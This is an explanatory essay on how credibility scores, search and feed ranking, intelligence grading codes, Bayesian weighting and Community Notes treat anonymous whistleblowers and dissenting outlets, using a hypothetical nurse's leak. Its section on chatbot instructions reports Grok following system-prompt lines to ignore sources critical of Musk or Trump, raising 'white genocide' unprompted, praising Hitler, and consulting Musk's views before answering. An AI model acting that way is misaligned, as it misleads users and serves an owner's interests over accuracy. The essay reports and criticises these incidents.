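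Preliminary results in *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* suggest that American conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than official sources, while liberals trusted official sources more. The experiment used a single news story, and the pattern could easily change with the party in power or the subject of the leak.

### Labels from a chatbot

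An AI system's verdict may influence more kinds of readers than a label from an organisation they associate with one political side. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines for accuracy. One group saw no labels, one saw political bias labels from Ground News, a service that compares outlets' coverage, one saw those labels reversed, and one saw ChatGPT's assessments of the headlines.

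Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings the most on average, but they worked less well on conservatives. ChatGPT's assessments had about the same effect across political groups. Participants gave the highest ratings to headlines that ChatGPT labeled accurate and the lowest to those it labeled inaccurate. Some of that gap may come from the headlines themselves, since ChatGPT presumably labeled as inaccurate the ones that already looked implausible. The numbers of likes, shares and comments made no significant difference.

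ChatGPT could also call a headline "unverified", and participants' ratings of those headlines fell between the extremes. "Unverified" would be a fair label for the nurse's story on the evening of the ministry's denial, but it would probably still reduce belief in the story, even though it doesn't mean the story is false.

Notes about confidence and sources in a chatbot's answer have smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong, and the wrong one about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots included source icons, a confidence rating or a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

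Participants rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers marked as low-confidence 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the confidence note affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. When the researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, the type of note no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. A gardener will soon see whether the plant is dying, but readers of the nurse's story might wait months to learn who was right. In the meantime, the chatbot's note could shape what they believe.

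Links to sources help only if people check them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent more time on an AI answer and clicked more when it came with references, but the researchers found no evidence that participants noticed invalid ones. A survey in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week. About a third of those users ask the chatbot to assess a source's reliability, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. Readers there may have good reason to distrust official outlets, so a chatbot that ranked government sources first, as the models in *Whose Facts Win?* did, would serve them poorly.

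### When a platform applies the score

A ranking change can affect what people read without their knowledge, so they can't choose to ignore it as they can a label. Facebook gave publishers a secret score for "news ecosystem quality", based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score normally had little influence on what users saw. According to a New York Times report quoted by Media Matters, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight several days after the November 2020 US election, when false claims about the vote were spreading. Engadget reports that CNN and NPR became more visible, while partisan sites such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible. Facebook reversed the change in December.

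Nobody outside Facebook seems to have measured how many readers each outlet gained or lost. The Federalist (2020), a conservative site, called Facebook's change censorship and cited a journalist who tweeted that conservative publishers had told him their reach had fallen. The liberal group Media Matters reported that the change had failed to reduce engagement as intended. Both had an interest in their conclusions, but they could both be partly right, since a post can reach fewer people and still draw plenty of comments from loyal readers.

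Facebook was more open about a rule that affected unnamed journalists. From June 2020 it ranked news lower if the publisher did not name its reporters or editorial staff. It dropped the rule in December 2021 because the signal "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem", according to an update to *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, 2020). The exile outlet would have broken this rule, but it is so small that losing all its readers would hardly show in figures for the whole network. Facebook also began to reduce the distribution of articles without original reporting, which would have helped the nurse's site against ten local sites that copied the ministry's press release.

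Twitter's labels for state media offer better data because each tweet's share count was public. In August 2020 Twitter began labelling the accounts of media controlled by certain governments as "state-affiliated" and stopped recommending them. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Fan Liang, Qinfeng Zhu and Gabriel Miao Li, 2022) compared 49,926 tweets from 33 Chinese media accounts before and after the labels appeared. Sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, especially for political news.

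The comparison cannot separate the label's effect on readers from the effect of Twitter's decision to stop recommending the accounts. The label also described who controlled an outlet, so Twitter treated the outlet's accurate and false reports the same way. In April 2023, under Elon Musk, Twitter gave the label to NPR, which its own policy had named as an example of an outlet that should not get it. Twitter soon changed the wording and then removed all such labels.

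### Google's 2017 change and the left-wing sites

The best-known complaint from dissenting outlets concerns a change to Google's search engine. In April 2017, after criticism of results that denied the Holocaust, Google announced that it had adjusted its ranking to "surface more authoritative pages and demote low-quality content". That August, *Google's new search protocol is restricting access* (Damon and North, 2017) gave traffic estimates for 13 left-wing and anti-war sites, including the World Socialist Web Site, which Damon and North wrote for. The figures came from SEMrush, which estimates how many visitors a site gets from search engines.

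| Site | Estimated fall in visits from Google |
|---|---|
| World Socialist Web Site | 67% |
| AlterNet | 63% |
| Global Research | 62% |
| Consortium News | 47% |
| Democracy Now! | 36% |
| WikiLeaks | 30% |
| The Intercept | 19% |

Combined traffic to all 13 sites had fallen by 45 per cent. By September it had fallen by 55 per cent, according to *Google intensifies censorship of left-wing websites* (Damon, 2017).

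The sites almost certainly lost readers, but how many and why is less certain. Salon's *"Fake news" or free speech* (2017) reports that AlterNet's own records showed a 40 per cent fall in search traffic by late September. SEMrush had estimated 63 per cent in August, so it probably overstated at least AlterNet's loss. By another company's count, AlterNet lost 2.9 million of its 5.5 million monthly visitors between March and September. AlterNet put its loss from search at more than a million, so some readers had probably stopped arriving by other routes too.

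Damon told Salon that the World Socialist Web Site's visits from Bing had also fallen, and he thought Bing was copying Google. A simpler explanation is that fewer people were searching for such sites after the excitement of the 2016 election, although cable news audiences on the left were growing. Damon and North also wrote that Google's evaluators had flagged and blackballed the sites directly. They offered no evidence, and Google's raters help test changes to the search engine, but their scores don't move individual pages. Google told Salon that it had not targeted any particular site and that politics played no part in its rankings.

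A comparison with mainstream sites of similar size would have helped. If they had lost as much traffic over the same months, the ranking change would be an unlikely cause, but if only the dissenting sites had lost traffic, the complaint would be much stronger.

### Did dissenting outlets lose more than inaccurate ones?

Nobody appears to have measured this. One of the sites that complained chose the 13 sites, all of them on the left, so the list contains no inaccurate mainstream outlets for comparison. The outlets do vary widely in quality. The Intercept, an investigative newsroom, lost the least, while Global Research, which has published conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, lost far more. That is roughly what Google said it wanted, but Democracy Now! and WikiLeaks fell in between, and two or three sites are too few to establish a pattern.

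The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (2019) examined Google's news results more systematically. Its statisticians built a model that predicted each outlet's share of the results from factors such as trustworthiness, then compared the predictions with the actual shares. According to Fox News, the New York Times got 7.7 per cent of the results against a predicted 9.2. Fox News got 3.2 per cent against a predicted 2.6. Far-right sites got few results because their trust scores were poor, and Gizmodo notes that the same was true of the left-wing Daily Kos.

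The study is good evidence that Google did not favour the left over the right. It is much weaker evidence about dissenters, because the model took the trust scores as given. If those scores undervalued an accurate outlet that contradicted officials, the model would have predicted a small share for it, and Google would have appeared fair in giving it one.

Small dissenting outlets are probably held back more by their size than by their politics. Researchers writing in The Conversation collected Google News recommendations and found that 49 per cent went to five national organisations, whatever people searched for. They noted that Google News favoured original reporting, but also large staffs and a high output of articles. A small site that breaks a story therefore benefits from its original reporting but is at a disadvantage on staff and output.

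In a fair test, researchers would first check outlets' accuracy themselves, without using anyone's ratings. They would then pair outlets with equally good records, one that often contradicted officials and one that seldom did, and compare their traffic before and after a ranking change. Platforms have the traffic data for this, but outsiders mostly have estimates like SEMrush's.

### What people expect when they speak

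There is less evidence about how ratings affect sources. Critics predicted that Objection would frighten sources off, and its founder did not deny the possibility when SAN asked, but this does not show that it has.

Research on whistleblowing shows that people care whether a report will achieve anything. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who did much to establish the field, argued in 1985 that an employee who sees wrongdoing weighs, among other things, whether reporting it is likely to stop it. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board later asked federal employees what would influence their decision to report, they gave more weight to whether the agency would act on the report than to how it would treat them.

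The decision can be written as a rough rule:

speak if (chance that it changes something × value of the change) > expected personal cost

Suppose the nurse puts the value of stopping the infections at 100 and the likely harm from exposure at 20. With a 30 per cent chance of success, speaking is worth 30, so the nurse speaks. If a low score halves the story's audience and the chance falls to 15 per cent, speaking is worth 15, and the nurse stays silent. A colleague about to retire, who puts the harm at 5, would speak in either case. If the rule is roughly right, scores would silence only people who were already close to staying quiet. The numbers here are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how many such people there are.

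Interviews with whistleblowers suggest that they think about audiences when they go to the press. Karin Assmann, a journalism researcher, spoke to 16 who had contacted reporters between the 1970s and the 2010s. According to the University of Georgia's *Whistleblowers losing faith in media impact*, they had looked for reporters with an established byline, knowledge of the subject and a dedicated audience. Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, checked the ratings of the television programme *60 Minutes* before he chose it. Thomas Drake, who exposed waste at the National Security Agency, wanted a reporter who understood encryption and would follow his safeguards.

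Many of the 16 whistleblowers now doubted that the press could still bring about change. Assmann suggested algorithms that "dictate what people pay attention to" as one possible reason, alongside shrinking newsrooms and corporate ownership. None of this concerns credibility scores in particular, and the accounts of 16 people who spoke out cannot show why others stayed silent. Many also said they trusted blogs or social media more than traditional outlets, so a future whistleblower who gives up on newspapers might post a video instead.

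### Fear of being watched

Studies of surveillance look at a different reason for silence, the fear of being noticed. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views dropped soon after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet, and their earlier upward trend turned into a decline. The readers had done nothing illegal, and most probably had no reason to think anyone was watching them in particular.

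In an experiment published the same year, Elizabeth Stoycheff found that reminding people of government monitoring made many of them less willing to express an opinion on Facebook if they thought most others disagreed. Penney followed up in 2017 with a survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, who said they would be more careful about what they wrote or searched for if they knew of surveillance or received a legal threat.

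These findings apply only partly to credibility scores, because scoring a news site does not involve monitoring its sources. But a nurse acting as a source might withdraw if they learned that the editor wanted to describe them in more detail to satisfy a rater, regardless of the size of the site's audience.

### The untested step

The argument that low scores silence people by making speech seem futile has four steps.

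| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A low score shrinks the outlet's audience | Measured for Twitter's state-media accounts, where the label came with demotion; disputed for Google and Facebook |
| Someone with evidence of wrongdoing learns of the score or the smaller audience | **Untested** |
| That person expects a report to achieve less | Plausible from Assmann's interviews |
| The person stays silent instead of going elsewhere | Surveys link doubt to silence about reporting at work, but not about going to the press |

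The second step is the most doubtful. Few nurses are likely to know what score a local news site has, and platforms kept some scores secret even from the publishers. But a source may notice that nobody shares the site's stories, or hear from the editor that traffic has collapsed, so the score could deter people who have never heard of it.

Scores could also encourage some people to speak. Someone who distrusts the press in general might use a rating to find a careful outlet, and the story might then persuade more readers. The number of whistleblowers would then stay the same or rise, and their evidence would move from small sites to large ones.

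A survey could test the second step by asking nurses whether they knew a local news site's score or had noticed its audience shrinking. An experiment could test the third and fourth steps together. Researchers could show nurses a description of hidden deaths on a ward and a local news site's home page, randomly varying whether the page showed a score of 95, a score of 52 or no score. Each nurse would then say how much they expected a story on that site to achieve and whom they would tell, with options including a regulator, the local site, a national newspaper, social media and nobody. The share choosing "nobody" would measure silence, and the other answers would show whether nurses had gone elsewhere instead. If 10 per cent of nurses chose "nobody" when shown no score and 15 per cent did when shown the low score, the researchers would need about 680 nurses in each group for an 80 per cent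 chance of detecting the difference.

Such an experiment would still measure intentions, and people often behave differently when their own jobs are at stake. A field study could count the tips that outlets receive before and after their ratings change, especially when a site crosses NewsGuard's 60-point threshold. It could then compare those counts with tips to similar sites whose ratings stayed the same. Newsrooms could supply monthly totals without sharing any information about the people who sent the tips.

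## Can a scoring system judge the evidence instead of the speaker?

A scoring system can grade the evidence for a claim separately from the person who makes it, and intelligence services have done this since the Second World War. But the speaker's standing often still affects the result, either because graders let one grade influence the other or because the evidence came from the speaker. The nurse's leak has the second problem, because the hospital records could settle the matter but only the nurse is known to have handled them.

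### One grade for the source, another for the information

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO and its members still use it. An officer who receives a report rates the source with a letter and the information with a number, and should decide each rating independently.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
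| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The nurse has never given anyone a story before and would get an F, which means only that the source has no track record. An E is for sources who have proved unreliable. A score from 0 to 100 has no equivalent of F, so a rater must either leave new sources unscored or give them a number that ranks them among the good and bad ones.

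F3 seems a fair grade for the leak on the first evening. The records do not count as confirmation, because they came from the same person as the story. If a doctor who had separately seen the files gave the same total, the number could improve to 2 or 1 while the letter stayed at F.

The code is less favorable to claims that contradict the official account. Under an older NATO standard, a grade of 5 meant that information "positively contradicts previously reported information". The hospital had already reported a lower death toll, so an officer who took those words literally would grade the nurse's report as improbable because it contradicted the hospital's figure.

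Officers also find it hard to assign the two grades independently. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace found that they mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. A 1978 study suggested that they used the source's reliability to judge the information's credibility, but not the reverse. If that happened here, the F would push the officer towards a 6 before anyone had opened the records.

People who read the grades also have trouble using them consistently. In a 1975 experiment by Samet, US Army captains were given two reports with different grades, such as A3 and C1, and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They later assigned a probability to each grade, and in about a third of cases the probabilities did not match their choices.

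In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated several grades on a scale from 0 to 100. When asked how accurate a report with each grade was likely to be, they rated E1 (a confirmed report from an unreliable source) slightly above A5 (an improbable report from an excellent source). When asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 higher. A second group, 175 members of the public, also found A5 more trustworthy but saw no clear difference in accuracy.

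The wording of a label may therefore matter a good deal. "Trustworthy" apparently makes people think of the speaker even when the question is about the information, and most rating companies use that word or a similar one. Strong confirmation also raised the analysts' ratings more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. If readers treat an F like an E, the same supporting evidence would help the nurse less than it would help an established contact. However, the participants saw only the codes, with no report attached, and they might have paid more attention to a real file of patient records than to a number.

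### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule, which gave the odds that a leaked file was genuine, can also combine different kinds of evidence into one figure. The weight of each piece of evidence is how likely it would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

odds after = odds before × ratio for the testimony × ratio for the document

Suppose an editor starts by giving the claim that the hospital hid deaths a 5 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. The editor thinks a nurse would be three times as likely to come forward with this account if the claim were true than if it were false, and that the records would be ten times as likely to turn up. Together, the testimony and the records raise the odds to 30 to 19, or 61 per cent. If the editor halves the ratio for the testimony to 1.5 because the nurse is unnamed, the odds fall to 15 to 19,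 or 44 per cent. These ratios are invented, but the example shows how discounting an unnamed source can move a claim from "probably true" to "probably false" even though no one has found a fault in the records.

A deduction of less than half would be fairer, because the editor has met the nurse and checked the staff rota. Halving has some basis in NAVEX's hotline data, where the odds that investigators confirmed an anonymous report were about half those for a named one, but those investigators did not know who had written the anonymous reports.

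The 61 per cent also depends on multiplying the ratios for the document and the testimony, which is correct only if, among true claims and separately among false ones, a document is as likely to appear with the testimony as without it. But a nurse who invents a story about hidden deaths has a strong reason to forge a list of them, so documents are not rare among false claims backed by a nurse's testimony. The document's ratio should compare how often a document appears among true claims backed by a nurse with how often one appears among false claims backed by a nurse, and that ratio may be far below 10.

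| How the editor treats the evidence | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Testimony alone | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Testimony and a document the nurse could not have forged | 30 to 19 | 61% |
| The same, with the testimony halved for the missing name | 15 to 19 | 44% |
| Testimony and a document the nurse could easily have forged | 3 to 19 | 14% |
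| Testimony, sound document and a doctor who saw the files separately | 90 to 19 | 83% |

The possible forgery weakens the claim much more than the missing name does. An editor with one free afternoon should check a mail signature or a public death register, since confirmation would bring the document's ratio back towards 10. The doctor in the last row adds almost nothing if he heard about the deaths from the nurse instead of seeing the files himself.

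The same mistake can also favour the ministry. Suppose the ministry would deny every false story of this kind and nine in ten true ones. Its denial then has a ratio of 0.9, which lowers the chance that the story is true from 61 to 59 per cent. If ten local sites republish the press release and a program counts each copy as a new denial, the chance drops to 33 per cent. The language models in *Whose Facts Win?* behaved somewhat like that program, since a second copy of a table swayed them almost as much as a second source did.

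Bayes' rule does not determine the starting figure. The same evidence gives 23 per cent with a 1 per cent starting chance and 88 per cent with a 20 per cent one. A developer who set the starting chance low for anything a ministry denies would favour the official account before any evidence arrived. The method's main advantage is that its assumptions are visible, so the nurse's editor could dispute the 5 per cent or the 1.5. A forger could also read them and would learn that documents count for more than testimony.

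### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, works without regard to who is speaking. Volunteers propose short notes to add context to a post, and other volunteers rate the notes. Contributors need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, but the public sees only an alias. By October 2024, contributors had written more than 1.28 million notes.

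X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Understanding Birdwatch*, a technical explainer that uses the system's original name, gives the formula for predicting how one user will rate one note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the average tendency of all raters, i_u is how lenient the user is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the software infers from past ratings. The note's score, i_n, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. X publishes the note when i_n reaches about 0.40 and withdraws it if the score later falls below 0.39.

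Suppose there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, all users are equally lenient, and μ is 0.3. One camp gives a note an average of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The software can explain this with a note viewpoint of 0.4 and a note score of 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. The note fails. A note that both camps rate at 0.8 has a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.5, and it passes. Numbers alone do not rescue the first note. If 39 of its 40 raters came from the friendly camp, its plain average would be 0.88, but its score would still be about 0.2. (The real software also pulls scores towards zero, so that a handful of ratings cannot carry a note over the line.)

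Suppose the ministry posts its denial on X, and a contributor proposes a note linking to the nurse's records. The nurse's anonymity doesn't count against the note. But if government supporters rate the note unhelpful and opponents rate it helpful, it won't be shown, however good the records are. The same rule protects the nurse's story, because a note calling it false would need approval from people who distrust the ministry. By contrast, a single fact-checker's verdict was enough to put a warning on the BMJ's article.

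Accurate notes do not always reach all users. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. X had not shown the notes to all users on 209 of them. Published notes seem to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 published notes about Covid-19 vaccines that year and judged about 97 per cent entirely accurate. They checked the notes against established medical evidence, which exists for vaccines but not for one ward's death toll.

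Contributors also get something like a source credibility score. In its second round of calculation, the published algorithm leaves out raters whose past ratings too often disagreed with the eventual result. This removes trolls, but it also removes people who were right before others agreed with them. Researchers have proposed weighting contributors by how consistent and informative their past ratings were, even when those ratings went against the consensus, and found that this method predicted ratings better.

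Organised groups can also sway the ratings. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a note refuting a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy was rated "helpful" in about three hours. The Telegram channel behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its "helpful" status. The journal's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another. A ministry with loyal followers could do the same to a note about the nurse's records.

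Notes often arrive late. An analysis of some 40,000 posts estimated that a note cut reposts by about 46 per cent once attached, but by only about 11 per cent over the post's whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened. In November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new way of scoring notes after criticism of the delays, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The same comment praised X for publishing its code, notes and ratings. Outsiders could not have measured the delay without them, and few rating companies publish as much.

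X has also turned to AI for speed. In July 2025 it opened a pilot that lets AI systems write notes, which people still rate. In early 2026 it began having an AI system draft a note when a contributor asks for one. In one test, people preferred an AI-written summary of several proposed notes to the best human note about three times in four. Haiwen Li and colleagues, some of whom work at X, warned in 2025 that AI writers could produce notes that are persuasive but wrong, or more notes than volunteers can keep up with. An AI writer asked about the nurse's story would probably also find the ministry's statement first and build its note around that, which could bring source preference into a system built to ignore the speaker.

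### What developers tell their chatbots

A developer can also instruct a chatbot how to weigh claims from officials and the press. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, Askell and Carlsmith want the chatbot's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want it to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They don't rank newspapers. They do expect scepticism towards low-quality websites, and a model might well count the small site that published the nurse's records as one.

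OpenAI (2025) gives more weight to acceptance. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, it asks for evidence from reliable sources and tells the models to divide their attention among views according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". The two go together for most questions, but on the evening of the ministry's denial the nurse's claim has some evidence and almost no acceptance, and OpenAI does not explain which should count for more. It does forbid models from refusing to discuss a polarising subject, arguing that refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is a question about the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square, which a model must answer in full although China censors the subject.

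Neither company mentions unnamed sources in these passages. Under either text, a good answer about the hospital would report the records, the denial and that nobody independent had yet compared them. The chatbots may not give that answer. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that a model may not live up to the document, and in the experiments by Khan, Dai and their colleagues, telling models to ignore a source's reputation mostly failed.

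Elon Musk's company xAI has gone furthest in telling a chatbot to distrust the press. Its chatbot, Grok, receives a set of instructions called a system prompt before each conversation, and the company can change these instructions overnight. In February 2025 users found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reverted the change and that its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made it without asking for approval.

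In May, xAI began publishing its prompts after another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. These instructions are close to Anthropic's position, and they applied equally to officials and journalists.

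The instructions of 6 July, which followed Musk's accusation that Grok was "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence, were different. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, they told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and said it had no need to tell the user so. They also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) noticed a tilt to the right within two days.

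The New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. It had earlier said that the right had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, but now it named the left. Several lines of the prompt had changed at once, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of the sentence about the media. They do show that a few sentences can change what Grok tells millions of people about contested facts.

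On 8 July Grok also posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison, a software developer who tracks such instructions, could not find that line in the prompt history xAI had published, so the published text was evidently incomplete. The published text also does not always explain Grok's behaviour. The Decoder reported that Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question, although its official prompt contained no instruction to do so.

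xAI soon removed the licence to be politically incorrect from the older Grok 3. It kept a version for Grok 4, and *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of that prompt, assumes bias in "media and X users" alike and prefers empirical evidence to anecdotal claims. For the nurse this would cut both ways. Hospital records are empirical evidence and a death toll is no subjective viewpoint, but a model could easily file the nurse's own account under anecdote. The presumption of bias also covers the newspaper and the person posting on X and leaves out the ministry. A chatbot that distrusts journalists, and has no matching instruction about officials, may end up closer to the official account than before.

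### Safeguards and what they cost

Whatever the method, a scorer could limit the harm to honest sources with some changes of procedure. Each of them also gives hoaxers something.

The easiest change is to show "not verified" separately from "unreliable", as the Admiralty code does with F and E. The software would have to be able to leave a question open, as some language models can. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Qwen2.5-14B gave "Can't be answered" a 46 per cent probability when the conflicting tables had no sources and 56 per cent when they had them. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the probability fell from 59 to 46 per cent, so naming the sources made that model more likely to choose between the tables. Readers would also need to understand the label, since people in Hoq's experiment believed "unverified" headlines less than those ChatGPT called accurate.

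A hoaxer can exploit the "not verified" rating by abandoning a site as soon as it is rated "unreliable" and opening another with a clean record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) shows that where people can change names freely, a community can do little better than treat all newcomers, including honest ones, with some suspicion. One remedy it discusses is a pseudonym that a trusted body issues only once to each person. A press-freedom group could issue these to exiled journalists, who would then have a record to protect without making their names public.

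The second safeguard is to deduct no points for anonymity that protects someone's safety. NewsGuard already concedes that its five-point penalty falls on reporters at risk, and a full waiver would add 17.5 points to the exile outlet's score. But a site that hides its owners, editors and writers and also fails NewsGuard's two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible sourcing, scores 42.5. The waiver would raise that to 60, just enough to pass. The waiver therefore needs a condition, such as a pass on false content or confirmation of the danger by an outside body, though that body would then hold names that a secret police force would want.

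The third is a right of reply. Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has required the largest platforms to give a media outlet their reasons and 24 hours to answer before they restrict its content for breaking their rules. That would have helped the BMJ. But an outlet qualifies only if it declares, among other things, that it publishes its legal name, contact details and owners, so the exile outlet could not use the right without exposing the people it is hiding. The delay can also be harmful, because a forged document that sets off a riot, as Newsweek's mistaken report did, can do its damage within a day. A platform could shorten the wait when lives are at risk, but governments facing a scandal will often claim that lives are at risk.

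The accused institution should also have a right to reply, but a bare denial should not change the score. The same standard would stop hoaxers from wearing down a small staff with appeals, since a rater could set aside any appeal that added nothing new.

The last safeguard is to recheck demoted claims later. Each year, a rating company could take a random sample of the claims it demoted a year earlier, have people who did not make the original decisions recheck them, and publish the number of mistakes. True claims are rare among those the authorities deny, so a sample of 100 might contain only four or five, enough to show that the problem exists but too few to measure it well. The company would learn more by also reviewing every demoted claim that came with documents.

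Reviewers would need a rule for claims that remain undecided. If they restored every claim that nobody had disproved, they would reward hoaxers whose stories cannot be checked, and a conspiracy site would advertise the decision as proof that it had been cleared. Moving such claims to "not verified" gives hoaxers and conspiracy sites less to boast about, but the nurse's story might stay in that category for years, until an inspector opened the hospital's files.
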